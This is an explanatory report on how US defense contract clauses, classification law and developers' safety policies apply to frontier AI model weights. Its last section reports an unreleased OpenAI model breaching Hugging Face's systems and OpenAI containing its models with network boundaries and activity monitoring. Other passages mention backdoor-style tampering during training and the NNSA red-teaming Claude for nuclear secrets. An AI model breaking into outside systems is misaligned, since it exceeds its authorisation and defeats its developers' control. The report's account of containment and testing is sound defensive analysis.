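The type of agreement determines which security clauses apply. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*, all four of the 2025 awards are two-year other transaction agreements. These agreements are binding, but the law does not treat them as procurement contracts. The standard clauses for procurement contracts come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most government buying, and its defense supplement (DFARS). An other transaction agreement contains those clauses only if the two sides write them in.

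Congress created this option so that the military could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. Prototype agreements usually require that a company with little recent experience of large defense contracts play a significant part. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that several administrations have tried to persuade developers of AI, robotics and quantum computing to bid for defense work. Having fewer mandatory clauses makes that easier, but it also means that more of the security terms depend on each side's bargaining power.

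HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" awarded in June 2025, a month before the department announced the four awards together. The database gives the award's potential value as $1,999,999, about one percent of the $200 million ceiling. That figure is probably the amount the department had committed, not the most it could spend.

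The record also names the other party as OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a separate legal entity. If another OpenAI company trains the models, a clause requiring "the contractor" to secure its computers might not cover the computers used for training. The two sides could avoid this by naming the parent company in the agreement or having it sign too.

These agreements can last well beyond the experimental stage. If the department chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, the department can legally award a follow-on production agreement without another competition. That agreement can also be an other transaction. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed and shows its possible end date moving from June 2026 to June 2027.

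Some security duties apply whatever the type of agreement, including the industrial security rules and the federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, which explicitly covers other transactions. Requirements for approved cloud services also apply, because they bind the agency that uses the service, but the main DFARS clause on contractors' own computers has to be negotiated.

The legal form of the May 2026 agreements is less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) called them procurement contracts, although some of the companies still had no formal contract. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that its part of the announcement referred to an agreement it had made earlier in the year, and Google had amended an existing contract, so those two agreements are probably still other transactions. If any of the remaining agreements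 are ordinary procurement contracts, the standard clauses apply to them by default.

Security terms in an other transaction are negotiable, so two developers could supply similar models for the same network under quite different requirements. Emil Michael described limits on use similarly in May, saying that guardrails were "negotiable" and that the companies had different views on them.

### The classified-contract clause and DD Form 254

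The standard clause for classified work, long numbered FAR 52.204-2, applies to the extent that a contract involves access to Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. The contractor must follow the industrial security rules and the security agreement it signed with the department to get its clearance. It must also put similar terms into any subcontract that involves classified access. If the government changes the security requirements after the contract is signed and this affects the contractor's costs, the price can be adjusted.

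Other transaction agreements do not automatically include the clause, but this makes little practical difference because a company's clearance already binds it to the same rules.

DD Form 254 specifies how those general rules apply to a particular contract. An official uses it to state the level of facility clearance the company needs and the highest level of classified material, if any, that it may store at its own site. The official also marks which special kinds of information the work involves, such as nuclear weapons data, compartmented intelligence or special access programs, and where the company will have access. For example, the company may be allowed to see classified information only at government or other contractors' sites, or it may be allowed to receive, store and produce classified documents at its own.

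Suppose a developer sends engineers to a combatant command to maintain a model on a Secret network. The form could require a Secret facility clearance, allow access to classified material only on government premises, and prohibit storage at the company's site. The developer would then not need to change anything in its own offices. If the same developer agreed to fine-tune the model on Secret reports in its own building, the form would have to allow it to store and produce Secret material there.

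DD Form 254 has space for security requirements that go beyond the industrial security rules, and the government often uses it for programs with special access controls. An official could perhaps try to use that space to demand protection for the weights of a developer's commercial models. But the form concerns classified information, so a separate term in the agreement would be a firmer basis. The Intercept does not mention a DD Form 254 for any of the four companies, although the work of OpenAI's embedded engineers would normally require one.

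### The clause for sensitive unclassified information

DFARS 252.204-7012 is the main security clause for defense contractors' own unclassified computers. It applies when a contractor handles "covered defense information", which is controlled unclassified information that the department marked and supplied for the contract, or that the contractor collected, developed, used or stored to do the work.

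The contractor must protect every unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits this information. For most systems, the standard is SP 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The edition the department has used for these contracts has 110 requirements. For example, the contractor must limit who can open files, require more than a password for many logins, keep records of what users do, and encrypt sensitive data when it leaves the system. If the contractor puts the information in an outside company's cloud, the cloud service must meet security standards equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level.

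The clause also requires the contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and to keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. The duty covers incidents that affect the protected systems or the information on them, so it would not normally cover a theft from a separate commercial data center.

Whether the clause covers model weights depends on how the developer made them. A base model that the developer trained with its own money for commercial customers is probably not covered defense information, even if the developer later sells it to the military. An agency's use of a commercial product, whether a model or a spreadsheet program, does not make the product itself sensitive government information.

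The clause could, however, apply to the weights of a government variant. One protected category is controlled technical information, which includes computer software with a military use if the government restricts its distribution. The weights might qualify if the department paid for the variant, helped to design it for targeting and limited who could have a copy. The clause would then cover the unclassified computers that stored them. No public source shows that the department has treated a variant this way.

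The information-sharing terms could also bring a copy of the base model under the clause indirectly. For example, the department might give a developer sensitive but unclassified test questions. If the developer's agreement contained the clause and the developer copied its model to the protected computer that held the questions, the same defenses would protect the questions and the copy, but not the original file on the commercial servers.

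The released agreements also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. If a developer refined a model on the department's protected data, the new weights might need protection too, as they might after fine-tuning on classified examples. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping such data out of any model it sells to the public.

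Even where the clause applies, NIST SP 800-171 does not require a developer to show that nobody altered its training data or planted hidden behavior in a model. Such tampering was the danger the government described in its case against Anthropic. NIST wrote the standard to keep information confidential, though many of its measures also make tampering harder.

### CMMC and off-the-shelf products

For years contractors largely vouched for their own compliance with these requirements. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires them to prove it before they win a contract. The department began adding CMMC to new contracts in November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years.

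CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers federal contract information, nonpublic information that the government provides or a contractor generates for it under a contract. It has 15 basic requirements, and the company assesses itself. Level 2 protects more sensitive information, including covered defense information, with the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Some contracts accept a self-assessment, while others require an outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against more capable attackers, and government staff do the assessment.

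A CMMC assessment covers the systems that handle the protected information and those that help secure them, not necessarily the whole company. A developer could put its defense work on a separate network of 200 laptops and a few servers, pass a Level 2 assessment there, and leave its training computers out of scope. The certificate would be valid, but the assessment would not have checked who could copy the model weights in the commercial data center. Like the clause on covered defense information, CMMC requirements are not automatically included in an other transaction agreement.

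The DFARS clause and CMMC both exempt contracts that are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. Such an item must be sold in substantial quantities on the commercial market and offered to the government without modification. The exemption does not extend to the wider category of commercial products, which allows some modification.

The off-the-shelf exemption may apply to AI models less often than its name suggests. Claude Gov is a modified version of a commercial model, which probably disqualifies it. An off-the-shelf item also has to be a supply, and access to a model over the internet is a service. Even an unmodified model is hard to fit into the definition if the developer delivers its weights to a classified network, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell copies of their leading models' weights to the public. They sell access in quantity, so the government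 would receive the model in a different form from other customers.

A simpler way for a developer to stay outside these rules is to receive no protected information. If a cloud company holds the defense contract and licenses a model, it has to pass the DFARS clause on to the developer only if the developer's part of the work involves covered defense information or support that the government has designated as critical to operations. Supplying the model file would not normally meet either condition. The classified-contract clause works similarly, but it has no exemption for commercial products.

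### FedRAMP and the department's cloud rules

The cloud rules come closest to protecting commercial weights because they apply to the computers that run the service. FedRAMP's controls for unclassified services include rules on user accounts, encryption, physical access and fixing software flaws, and they are stricter for more sensitive data. The Department of Defense adds its own requirements for each impact level. Another DFARS clause, 252.239-7010, applies when a procurement contract uses the cloud to deliver computing services to the department. It requires the contractor to follow the department's cloud requirements, keep government data within US territory or on department premises unless an official allows otherwise, and use that data only as the contract permits.

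All these controls apply only inside the service's authorization boundary, so they do not cover a commercial copy of the model's weights in a different data center. Inside the boundary, the rules treat the weights much like any other file on the servers.

At Impact Level 2, however, government users can share a service with the public. If a developer obtained approval for its ordinary commercial service, the boundary could include the servers that process all users' requests, and the controls would then protect the base model's weights on those servers. The controls would not cover the separate computers used to train the model unless the developer chose to include them.

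Level 6 requires dedicated infrastructure, so its controls protect only a copy of the model that the provider keeps separate from the commercial one. Maginative reported in 2025 that Google's award included an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud already cleared for Level 6. That clearance is evidence that Google can protect a classified installation, but it is little evidence of how well Google protects the servers that run Gemini for the public.

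### New AI contract terms in 2026

In 2026, the government also proposed new contract language for AI. The department launched an AI strategy early in the year that includes seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to speed up military use, according to The Government Contractor (2026), a legal publication. Hegseth's memorandum on the strategy also ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. This term, which Anthropic rejected, protects the government's freedom to use a model but adds no duty to guard the weights.

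In March the General Services Administration proposed an AI clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", for the contracts through which many agencies buy commercial products. Its safeguards were mainly for government data, which contractors could not have used to train their commercial models. The clause would also have required contractors to grant a license for any lawful government purpose. The proposal was not binding, and it would not automatically have applied to the Pentagon's other transaction agreements.

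The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in a report on the military AI business that rules and oversight can decide whether a program succeeds, and that they are needed throughout acquisition, training, refinement and deployment. Most standard contract clauses take effect when government information reaches a contractor or when an agency starts to use a service, by which time the developer has usually finished training the base model. AI-security provisions in recent defense authorization acts could change this, but only if the Defense Department turns them into requirements for contractors.

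The table's second and third columns summarize each instrument's rules. The last column is an inference about a base model that a company trained without government data.

| Instrument | Does it apply automatically to an other transaction agreement? | What the text protects | Does it reach the base model's weights on commercial servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.204-2 and DD Form 254 | The clause does not, but the industrial security rules apply if the company needs classified access | Classified information | No, as long as the weights are unclassified |
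| DFARS 252.204-7012 and NIST SP 800-171 | No, though a separate federal rule requires some incident reporting | Covered defense information and the contractor's unclassified systems that handle it | Probably not, unless the weights share a system with that information |
| CMMC | No | Federal contract information and more sensitive unclassified information | Probably not, because a company can keep its commercial servers outside the assessment |
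| FedRAMP | Yes in effect, because it binds agencies that use cloud services for unclassified work | An approved cloud service and the data in it | Only if those servers are part of the approved service |
| The department's cloud requirements | Yes in effect, because its offices need approved services, though the DFARS cloud clause must be negotiated | A cloud service approved for a given impact level | Possibly at Level 2, where the public can share the service; no at Level 6, which needs separate infrastructure |
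| "Any lawful use" language | The 2026 order covers the department's AI service contracts, but each company still has to agree | The government's freedom to use the model | No |
| General Services Administration's draft AI clause | No | Mainly government data and the government's right to use the system | No |
| A security term written for one agreement | Only if the two sides negotiate it | Whatever they specify | It could, but no published term is known to do so |

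## Why do the commercial weights and their training stay outside?

Most of the government's security rules follow the government's own information. A commercial model's weights normally contain none, and no official can make them secret merely because they are valuable or dangerous. The argument for leaving them outside the classified rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
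2. A contractor's duties under the industrial security program attach to classified information.
3. The developer made the base model privately, apart from its government contracts, and the government buys only the use of it.
4. The base model's weights and the work of training them therefore carry none of those duties.

The argument holds for an ordinary commercial model. It is weaker for a variant that a developer trains on classified information or builds to order for the government, and it does not work for nuclear weapons information, which has its own law.

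### The legal test for classification

Section 1.1 of Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying information for the first time. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be something that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. It must belong to one of eight listed categories. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under the July 20, 2026 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification*, officials still classify information according to the order.

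The weights of a leading model could plausibly meet the conditions on subject and damage. The subject categories include scientific and technological matters related to national security, the capabilities of certain systems, and weapons of mass destruction. An official could argue that a stolen copy would help a hostile military break into American networks.

The commercial weights and their training stay outside the order because the government doesn't own them. Even the order's definition of "information" covers only knowledge and documents that the government owns, controls, produced or had produced, so it excludes weights that a company made for itself.

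Other parts of the order also weigh against classifying private research. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, or classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If there is significant doubt about whether something needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified.

If a contractor believes that material it originated outside a classified contract should be classified, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to protect the material as though it were classified, mark it as awaiting a decision, and send it to the agency with an interest in the subject. The executive order gives the agency 30 days to decide.

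But to be eligible for classification, the material must incorporate classified information to which the contractor already had access, and the government must own or control at least part of it or have helped produce it. A base model that a company trained on public and licensed text for its own customers meets neither requirement. The order's four conditions don't include the first requirement, so the contractor rule makes private work harder to classify than the order alone would. A developer alarmed by its newest model could still submit it, but it could hardly sell access to the public while protecting the weights as though they were Secret.

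A NASA rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*, covers a similar situation. If NASA declines to support an inventor's proposal but would want to classify it if it were under government jurisdiction, the agency can't classify it. NASA should instead advise the inventor why it would be appropriate to safeguard the idea, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to release. The rule does not apply to AI developers' contracts with the Pentagon, but it illustrates how little an agency can do under classification law about private information it wants protected.

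### Duties follow the secret

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the industrial security program covers classified information "disclosed to, or developed by contractors". A company can therefore produce classified information as well as receive it. If its engineers write a Secret report under a classified contract, they must protect it as they would one from the government.

The contracting agency decides which parts of the work are classified. It must list the specific classified information in the contract's security paperwork (DD Form 254, for the Defense Department) and give the company guidance on classifying whatever it produces. For example, the guidance might classify a model's error rate on real targeting data as Secret but leave the model's name and ordinary features unclassified. A company that disagrees can challenge the decision but must protect the information in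 the meantime.

A few duties extend further, such as reporting possible espionage at a contractor's uncleared sites to the FBI, but none sets a standard for protecting unclassified weights. This premise is the most certain of the three because it describes what the program's rules cover and doesn't depend on how a particular model was developed.

### A model made apart from the contract

When the Pentagon announced its four awards in July 2025, the companies were already selling their models to the public, so it was easy to say that they had made the models before the government became a customer. That gets harder to say with each new model. A company that trained a base model in 2026 did so after it had a defense contract, knowing that the military would probably use the model.

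The argument therefore depends on who commissioned the training, who paid for it, and whose data went into it, rather than on dates. A truck maker that designs a new engine for all its customers does not produce it "for" the army, even if the army has a standing order for trucks. Likewise, a new commercial model is still a private product if the developer would have trained it anyway.

This separation is most likely to fail through data. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays isolated in the government's environment and is not used to train or improve its public or commercial models (Military Times, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026). This is the company's own statement, and it concerns an unclassified portal. On a classified network, the air gap gives better assurance because prompts can't reach the developer's servers by accident.

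People can still carry information out in their heads. Suppose a cleared engineer learns from a classified briefing how a foreign intelligence service hides its malicious code. She then writes training examples so that the next commercial model will recognize the technique. Her examples restate classified information, so they are classified too, and she has put them on a system that isn't approved for them. The developer would have a security violation and a difficult decision about what to do with any model it had already trained on the examples. Keeping cleared engineers away from commercial training would prevent this, but the company would then benefit less from their experience.

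### A variant trained on classified data

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted at length in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. A company would train a copy of its model on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, in a data center accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would still own the data, but company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases.

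Training on classified data would be new, since earlier training contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Officials intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed. The reports describe a plan, so they don't show that anyone had trained a frontier model on classified data.

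If someone did, the new weights would probably be classified, because a secret stays classified when someone restates it in a new form. The order defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium, which is broad enough to include a file of weights. Whoever marks the file would also have to list the source materials, possibly thousands of them, and apply the longest period of secrecy among them.

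Some such files might not "incorporate" a secret, because a model could learn the usual format of an intelligence report without memorizing anything in it. But nobody can confirm this by reading the weights, and failing to extract a secret by asking questions does not prove that none is there. A careful security officer would therefore classify the whole file at the level of the most sensitive report in its training data.

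The base model would stay unclassified because the training changes only the copy in the accredited center. The developer can separate the two more cleanly with a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the adjustments in a second, much smaller file. Under the contractor rules, if only a small part of a document is classified, the author should put that part in a classified addendum whenever possible. The file of adjustments could serve as a similar addendum to the model.

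Training on secrets also makes it harder to control who sees them, which may keep such variants rare. Unlike a database, which can check whether each user has permission to open a given file, a model trained on the files can't reliably enforce those permissions. An analyst with access to one compartment might ask an innocent question and receive an answer drawn from another.

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who studies defense technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune (2026) that perhaps 100 or 200 people in the intelligence agencies care deeply about this kind of question. She expects millions of business people to face it too, though with less at stake. If a law firm trained a model on all its case files, a lawyer might unknowingly get confidential information about a colleague's client from it. An agency can avoid the problem without changing the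 weights by letting the model search only the files the user is allowed to open.

When a classified contract ends, the company must return the information the government provided and deliver anything it still owes under the contract. It may keep copies of government material for two years unless the agency objects. A developer that had tuned a model on classified information at its own approved site would therefore have to hand over the tuned model if the contract called for it, and could not use what the model had learned from that information in its next commercial release.

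### A model built to order or partly at public expense

A model that a company builds to a government order is "produced for" the government, so it can meet the ownership condition even if no secret went into it. It would become classified only if an official decided that disclosure would cause damage, or if the contract's guidance listed the weights among its classified elements.

The disputed "OpenAI Mission Models" show why an official might want to classify a model's weights. The Pentagon's draft called for models with minimal refusal rates, though OpenAI denies agreeing to this wording. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan specific attacks or choose targets for strikes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told reporters that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. Anyone who stole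 such a model would not have to remove the safeguards, which is a fair reason to guard it more closely than the public version. But a developer can reduce refusals by training on invented examples, so the weights might contain nothing secret, and they would stay unclassified until an official classified them.

A government order for an adapted version of a model covers the adaptation and doesn't change the base model's status. If the government instead commissioned a base model from scratch, paid for it and specified how the company should train it, officials could classify the weights, training data and methods together. The developers' published agreement terms describe no such order.

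Partial funding is a harder case because the contractor rule covers material that is "partially or wholly" the government's, so a company can't escape it just by paying some of the cost. The 2025 awards paid for prototypes, which Maginative described as workflows that could read classified data and reason across it inside Maven and Advana, the department's data platform. The government could reasonably claim that these workflows were produced for it. They consist of instructions, database connections and software that passes results from one step to the next, all of which a developer can build without changing the underlying model.

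The claim would be stronger for any refinement of the models themselves, which the released agreements also mention. If the department paid a developer to improve a model's analysis of intelligence and the developer put the improvement into its commercial product, part of that product would arguably have been made for the government. Even then, an official could not easily classify that part. It would also have to incorporate classified information if the work took place outside a classified contract, or be covered by the contract's guidance if the work took place inside one.

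A government that paid only a very small share of a model's cost would also have a weak case for controlling the whole model. The database record for OpenAI's award shows about $2 million, which might pay for a prototype but could hardly have paid for a frontier model.

### Assembled facts and leaked documents

A public model can gather scattered facts about a military base, such as its suppliers, job notices and flight patterns, and infer something the Pentagon would rather not disclose. Officials may classify such a compilation only if it meets the ordinary standard for classification, including the condition on ownership.

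The status of an answer can therefore depend on who asked for it. If an Air Force analyst has a model assemble the facts, the government has produced the result and an official can classify it, but the government has not produced the same answer when a journalist gets it from the public version. The answer does not make the model's weights classified in either case.

Leaked documents fit the argument less well, because classified information stays classified when someone publishes it without permission. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors must keep protecting such information until the responsible agency tells them otherwise. If an employee downloads it, the company must also notify the agency that oversees its clearance, so that they can decide how to handle the spill.

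Developers train base models on huge collections of text from the public web, which may well include leaked government files. Under a strict reading of the rule, a cleared developer with such a collection could be holding classified information on commercial servers not approved for it. If the model had memorized passages from the leaks, its weights could contain classified information too.

This does not bring the whole model under classification. The rule on private material refers to access that a contractor "was given", which seems to mean authorized access, and a developer that found the documents on the open web did not have that. The duty would concern the leaked passages, and the company could deal with them by deleting the documents from its training data and blocking the model from repeating them, while still leaving the weights poorly guarded. But the case shows that "the base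 model contains no classified information" is an assumption about what the developer collected, and probably no one has fully checked it.

### Nuclear weapons information

Information about nuclear weapons can be classified even if it is privately owned. Executive Order 13526 leaves this information, known as restricted data, to the Atomic Energy Act. Energy Department regulations cited in the contractor rule allow the department to classify restricted data that a private person or company generated without government help.

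The premise about ownership therefore fails here, but it is unclear how much of a model the exception could cover. If a user asked a commercial model about published physics and it worked out an unpublished step in a bomb's design, the Energy Department could perhaps classify the answer. The weights contain that step only in the sense that they can produce it, as a trained physicist might, and the contractor rule does not specify whether such an ability counts as data.

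The department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, has dealt with the danger by working with the developer Anthropic. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Anthropic disclosed that November in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model, including details that could help someone develop a weapon. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

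Anthropic had a practical reason to cooperate, since its employees could not judge which answers were dangerous without knowing the underlying secrets. The company said the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone", as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into benign and concerning ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. To protect users' privacy, the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, and the agency checked its answers. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

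The result is encouraging but limited, because invented prompts may be easier to judge than those of a patient user who hides a harmful purpose behind ordinary questions. Anthropic says the classifier already runs on Claude's traffic and that early results with real conversations are good. The warning signs it uses are presumably unclassified, since it runs on a commercial service, although the people who chose them had access to classified information.

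The classifier checks conversations that pass through Anthropic's servers. It does not protect the weights, so someone who stole them could run Claude without it. The Energy Department has the best legal basis of any agency for treating private information as secret. But in its documented work with Anthropic, it used its expertise to test the model and filter its answers, and did not place the weights under nuclear secrecy rules.

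### What the government gets when it buys a model

When the Pentagon buys a commercial model, it normally gets a license to use the model on agreed terms, and the developer keeps ownership. The department's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programs also assumes that the developer grants rights by license, as Roland Trope explains in Business Law Today.

The department usually asks for the rights it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people to use it. These do not usually include a right to upgrade the product. An agency might therefore be allowed to run an AI model's weights for years and connect them to new databases, but need the developer's consent to fine-tune them.

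The department's concern about such rights comes from long experience. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2006 that the Army and Air Force had trouble changing their maintenance plans for some weapons, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport aircraft, because they lacked rights to the technical data. The department wants to avoid the same dependence on AI developers, and its guide seeks enough rights to maintain and improve a system. These reasons for wanting better access to a model do not give the department any say in how the developer guards its own copy.

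The government can also have strong rights against a supplier without owning the product. Under the standard disputes clause in ordinary procurement contracts, a contractor must keep working while the two sides argue over a claim. Trope thinks Google probably could not have quit its original Maven contract in response to its employees' protests. But the right to make a company finish a job does not by itself let the government decide who may see the company's technology.

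The executive order does not define "control", but whether the government can decide who else may have the information is a more sensible test than whether it controls a copy. If controlling the copy of the weights on its classified computers were enough, an official could also classify any novel in an agency's library. The government can't stop Anthropic from offering Claude to a bank or even, as it conceded in the California case, to a military contractor's accountants.

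The government could buy a broader license that lets it alter the weights without the developer or makes it the only customer for a variant. Either would strengthen its claim to control that variant, but the company would still own the base model and could run it anywhere.

### An illustration of the theft risk

The practical effect depends on how many copies of the model exist and how well each one is guarded. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer keeps the weights at ten commercial sites, each with an independent 1% chance of theft per year. The chance that no theft occurs in a year is 0.99^10, or about 90.44%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.56%.

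Adding a copy on a classified network, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, raises the total to about 9.65%. Perfect protection of the classified copy would only bring it back to 9.56%, a reduction of less than one hundredth of the total risk. These numbers are invented, and no public source gives the real ones. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly risk from the ten commercial sites | Yearly risk with the classified site added |
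|---|---|---|
| 1% at each commercial site and 0.1% at the classified site | 9.56% | 9.65% |
| The same, but nobody can steal the classified copy | 9.56% | 9.56% |
| 0.5% at each commercial site and 0.1% at the classified site | 4.89% | 4.98% |
| 0.1% at every site | 1.00% | 1.09% |
| A single failure, with a 1% yearly risk, exposes all ten commercial sites; 0.1% at the classified site | 1.00% | 1.10% |

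Halving the risk at the commercial sites reduces the total risk far more than making the classified copy completely safe. The assumption that the sites are independent is the weakest part of the example. A stolen administrator's password might give access to all ten at once, and the same engineers may look after every site. The last row shows the extreme case, in which all ten fail together. The total risk is much lower there because the ten sites count as one possible failure, but the commercial sites still account for about nine tenths of it.

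The calculation treats every copy as equally useful to a thief. Someone who stole the base model would lack the government's adaptation, such as whatever distinguishes Claude Gov from ordinary Claude. But the base model is the expensive part, and a foreign intelligence service could use its own documents and linguists to fine-tune it for its own needs.

A thief might extract secrets from a variant trained on classified reports, or from the prompts and logs on a classified network, that the commercial copies don't contain. Protecting them matters a great deal, even though it hardly changes the chance that someone steals the base model.

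### Is the program failing?

A defender of the industrial security program would answer that the illustration is the wrong test, because the program exists to protect the government's secrets. A thief who copies commercial weights from a developer's data center learns nothing about military plans, intelligence sources or what analysts have asked the model. On this view, the program works as designed and is not to blame for the theft.

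There are also good reasons to limit classification. The order's preamble calls the free flow of information essential to the nation's progress. If officials could classify private research whenever it became powerful enough, a company might lose the right to sell its product or even discuss it. Many researchers at AI companies are foreign nationals who could not get the usual clearances, so they would have to stop working on the classified research. Classifying it might slow the government's own suppliers more than its rivals.

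This answer is convincing about what the program is for, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe enough, or that a developer's clearance is evidence of that. It also addresses theft better than sabotage. If someone tampered with a model during commercial training, a danger the government raised in its case against Anthropic, the model could mislead people who work with secrets even if no classified file had leaked.

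A duty to protect weights for their own sake would need some other legal basis. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, does not provide one through licensing. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order bars officials from reading any of its provisions as authority for mandatory licenses or permits for AI models.

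## What protects the weights that stay outside?

Weights on a developer's commercial servers are protected mainly by the developer's own security. Each of the four companies describes that security in a frontier safety policy, which explains how it will handle severe risks from its models. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and later counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company can rewrite its policy at any time. Anthropic, which calls its policy voluntary, issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

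### RAND's five security levels

The policies use different terms, so people often compare them on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. The scale grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
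| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The leading state hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, in their highest-priority operations |

To approach the top levels, a developer would have to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems and give very few people access. For Level 5, RAND also recommended fully isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that runs a model without letting anyone read its weights.

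*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which summarizes Anthropic's reasons for its 2026 policy, cites RAND's judgment that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community.

Anthropic gave a more recent estimate in its August 2026 risk report. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. This implies that no developer has reached Level 5, and probably that none has reached Level 4. The admission is more credible about Anthropic than about its rivals, because a company has little reason to understate its own defenses and cannot inspect anyone else's.

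### What the four developers promise

**Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They are meant to keep the weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists (people who break into computers for a political cause).

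Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic (2026), the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can ask for temporary access, so the standard does not cover theft by the people best placed to steal the weights.

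Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it commits to itself. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, the company thinks the model's developer would probably need security close to RAND's Level 4. For its own models at that threshold, it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, because it says it cannot meet the higher standard regardless of what its competitors do.

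Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" such a weapons program, and the August risk report said Anthropic's models might provide significant help but did not meet the new test. The Level 4 recommendation might already have applied under the old wording.

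Outsiders have few guaranteed chances to check any of this. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each risk report. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also demand a review, but had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it doesn't assess how well the security works.

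**OpenAI.** OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must have safeguards during development as well. The second rule matters for theft because a model's weights are worth stealing even before its release.

A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. It also asked for outside audits or published results of test break-ins. OpenAI's checks are internal. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

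In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, but kept the older framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared close to the Critical threshold for hacking ability.

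OpenAI also redrew the network boundaries of its research computers so that one compromised task could not by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks, SecurityWeek reported. New monitoring tracks a model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text, and automated systems check anything unusual. OpenAI made these changes to contain its own models, but the network boundaries should also hinder a human thief who gains control of one task.

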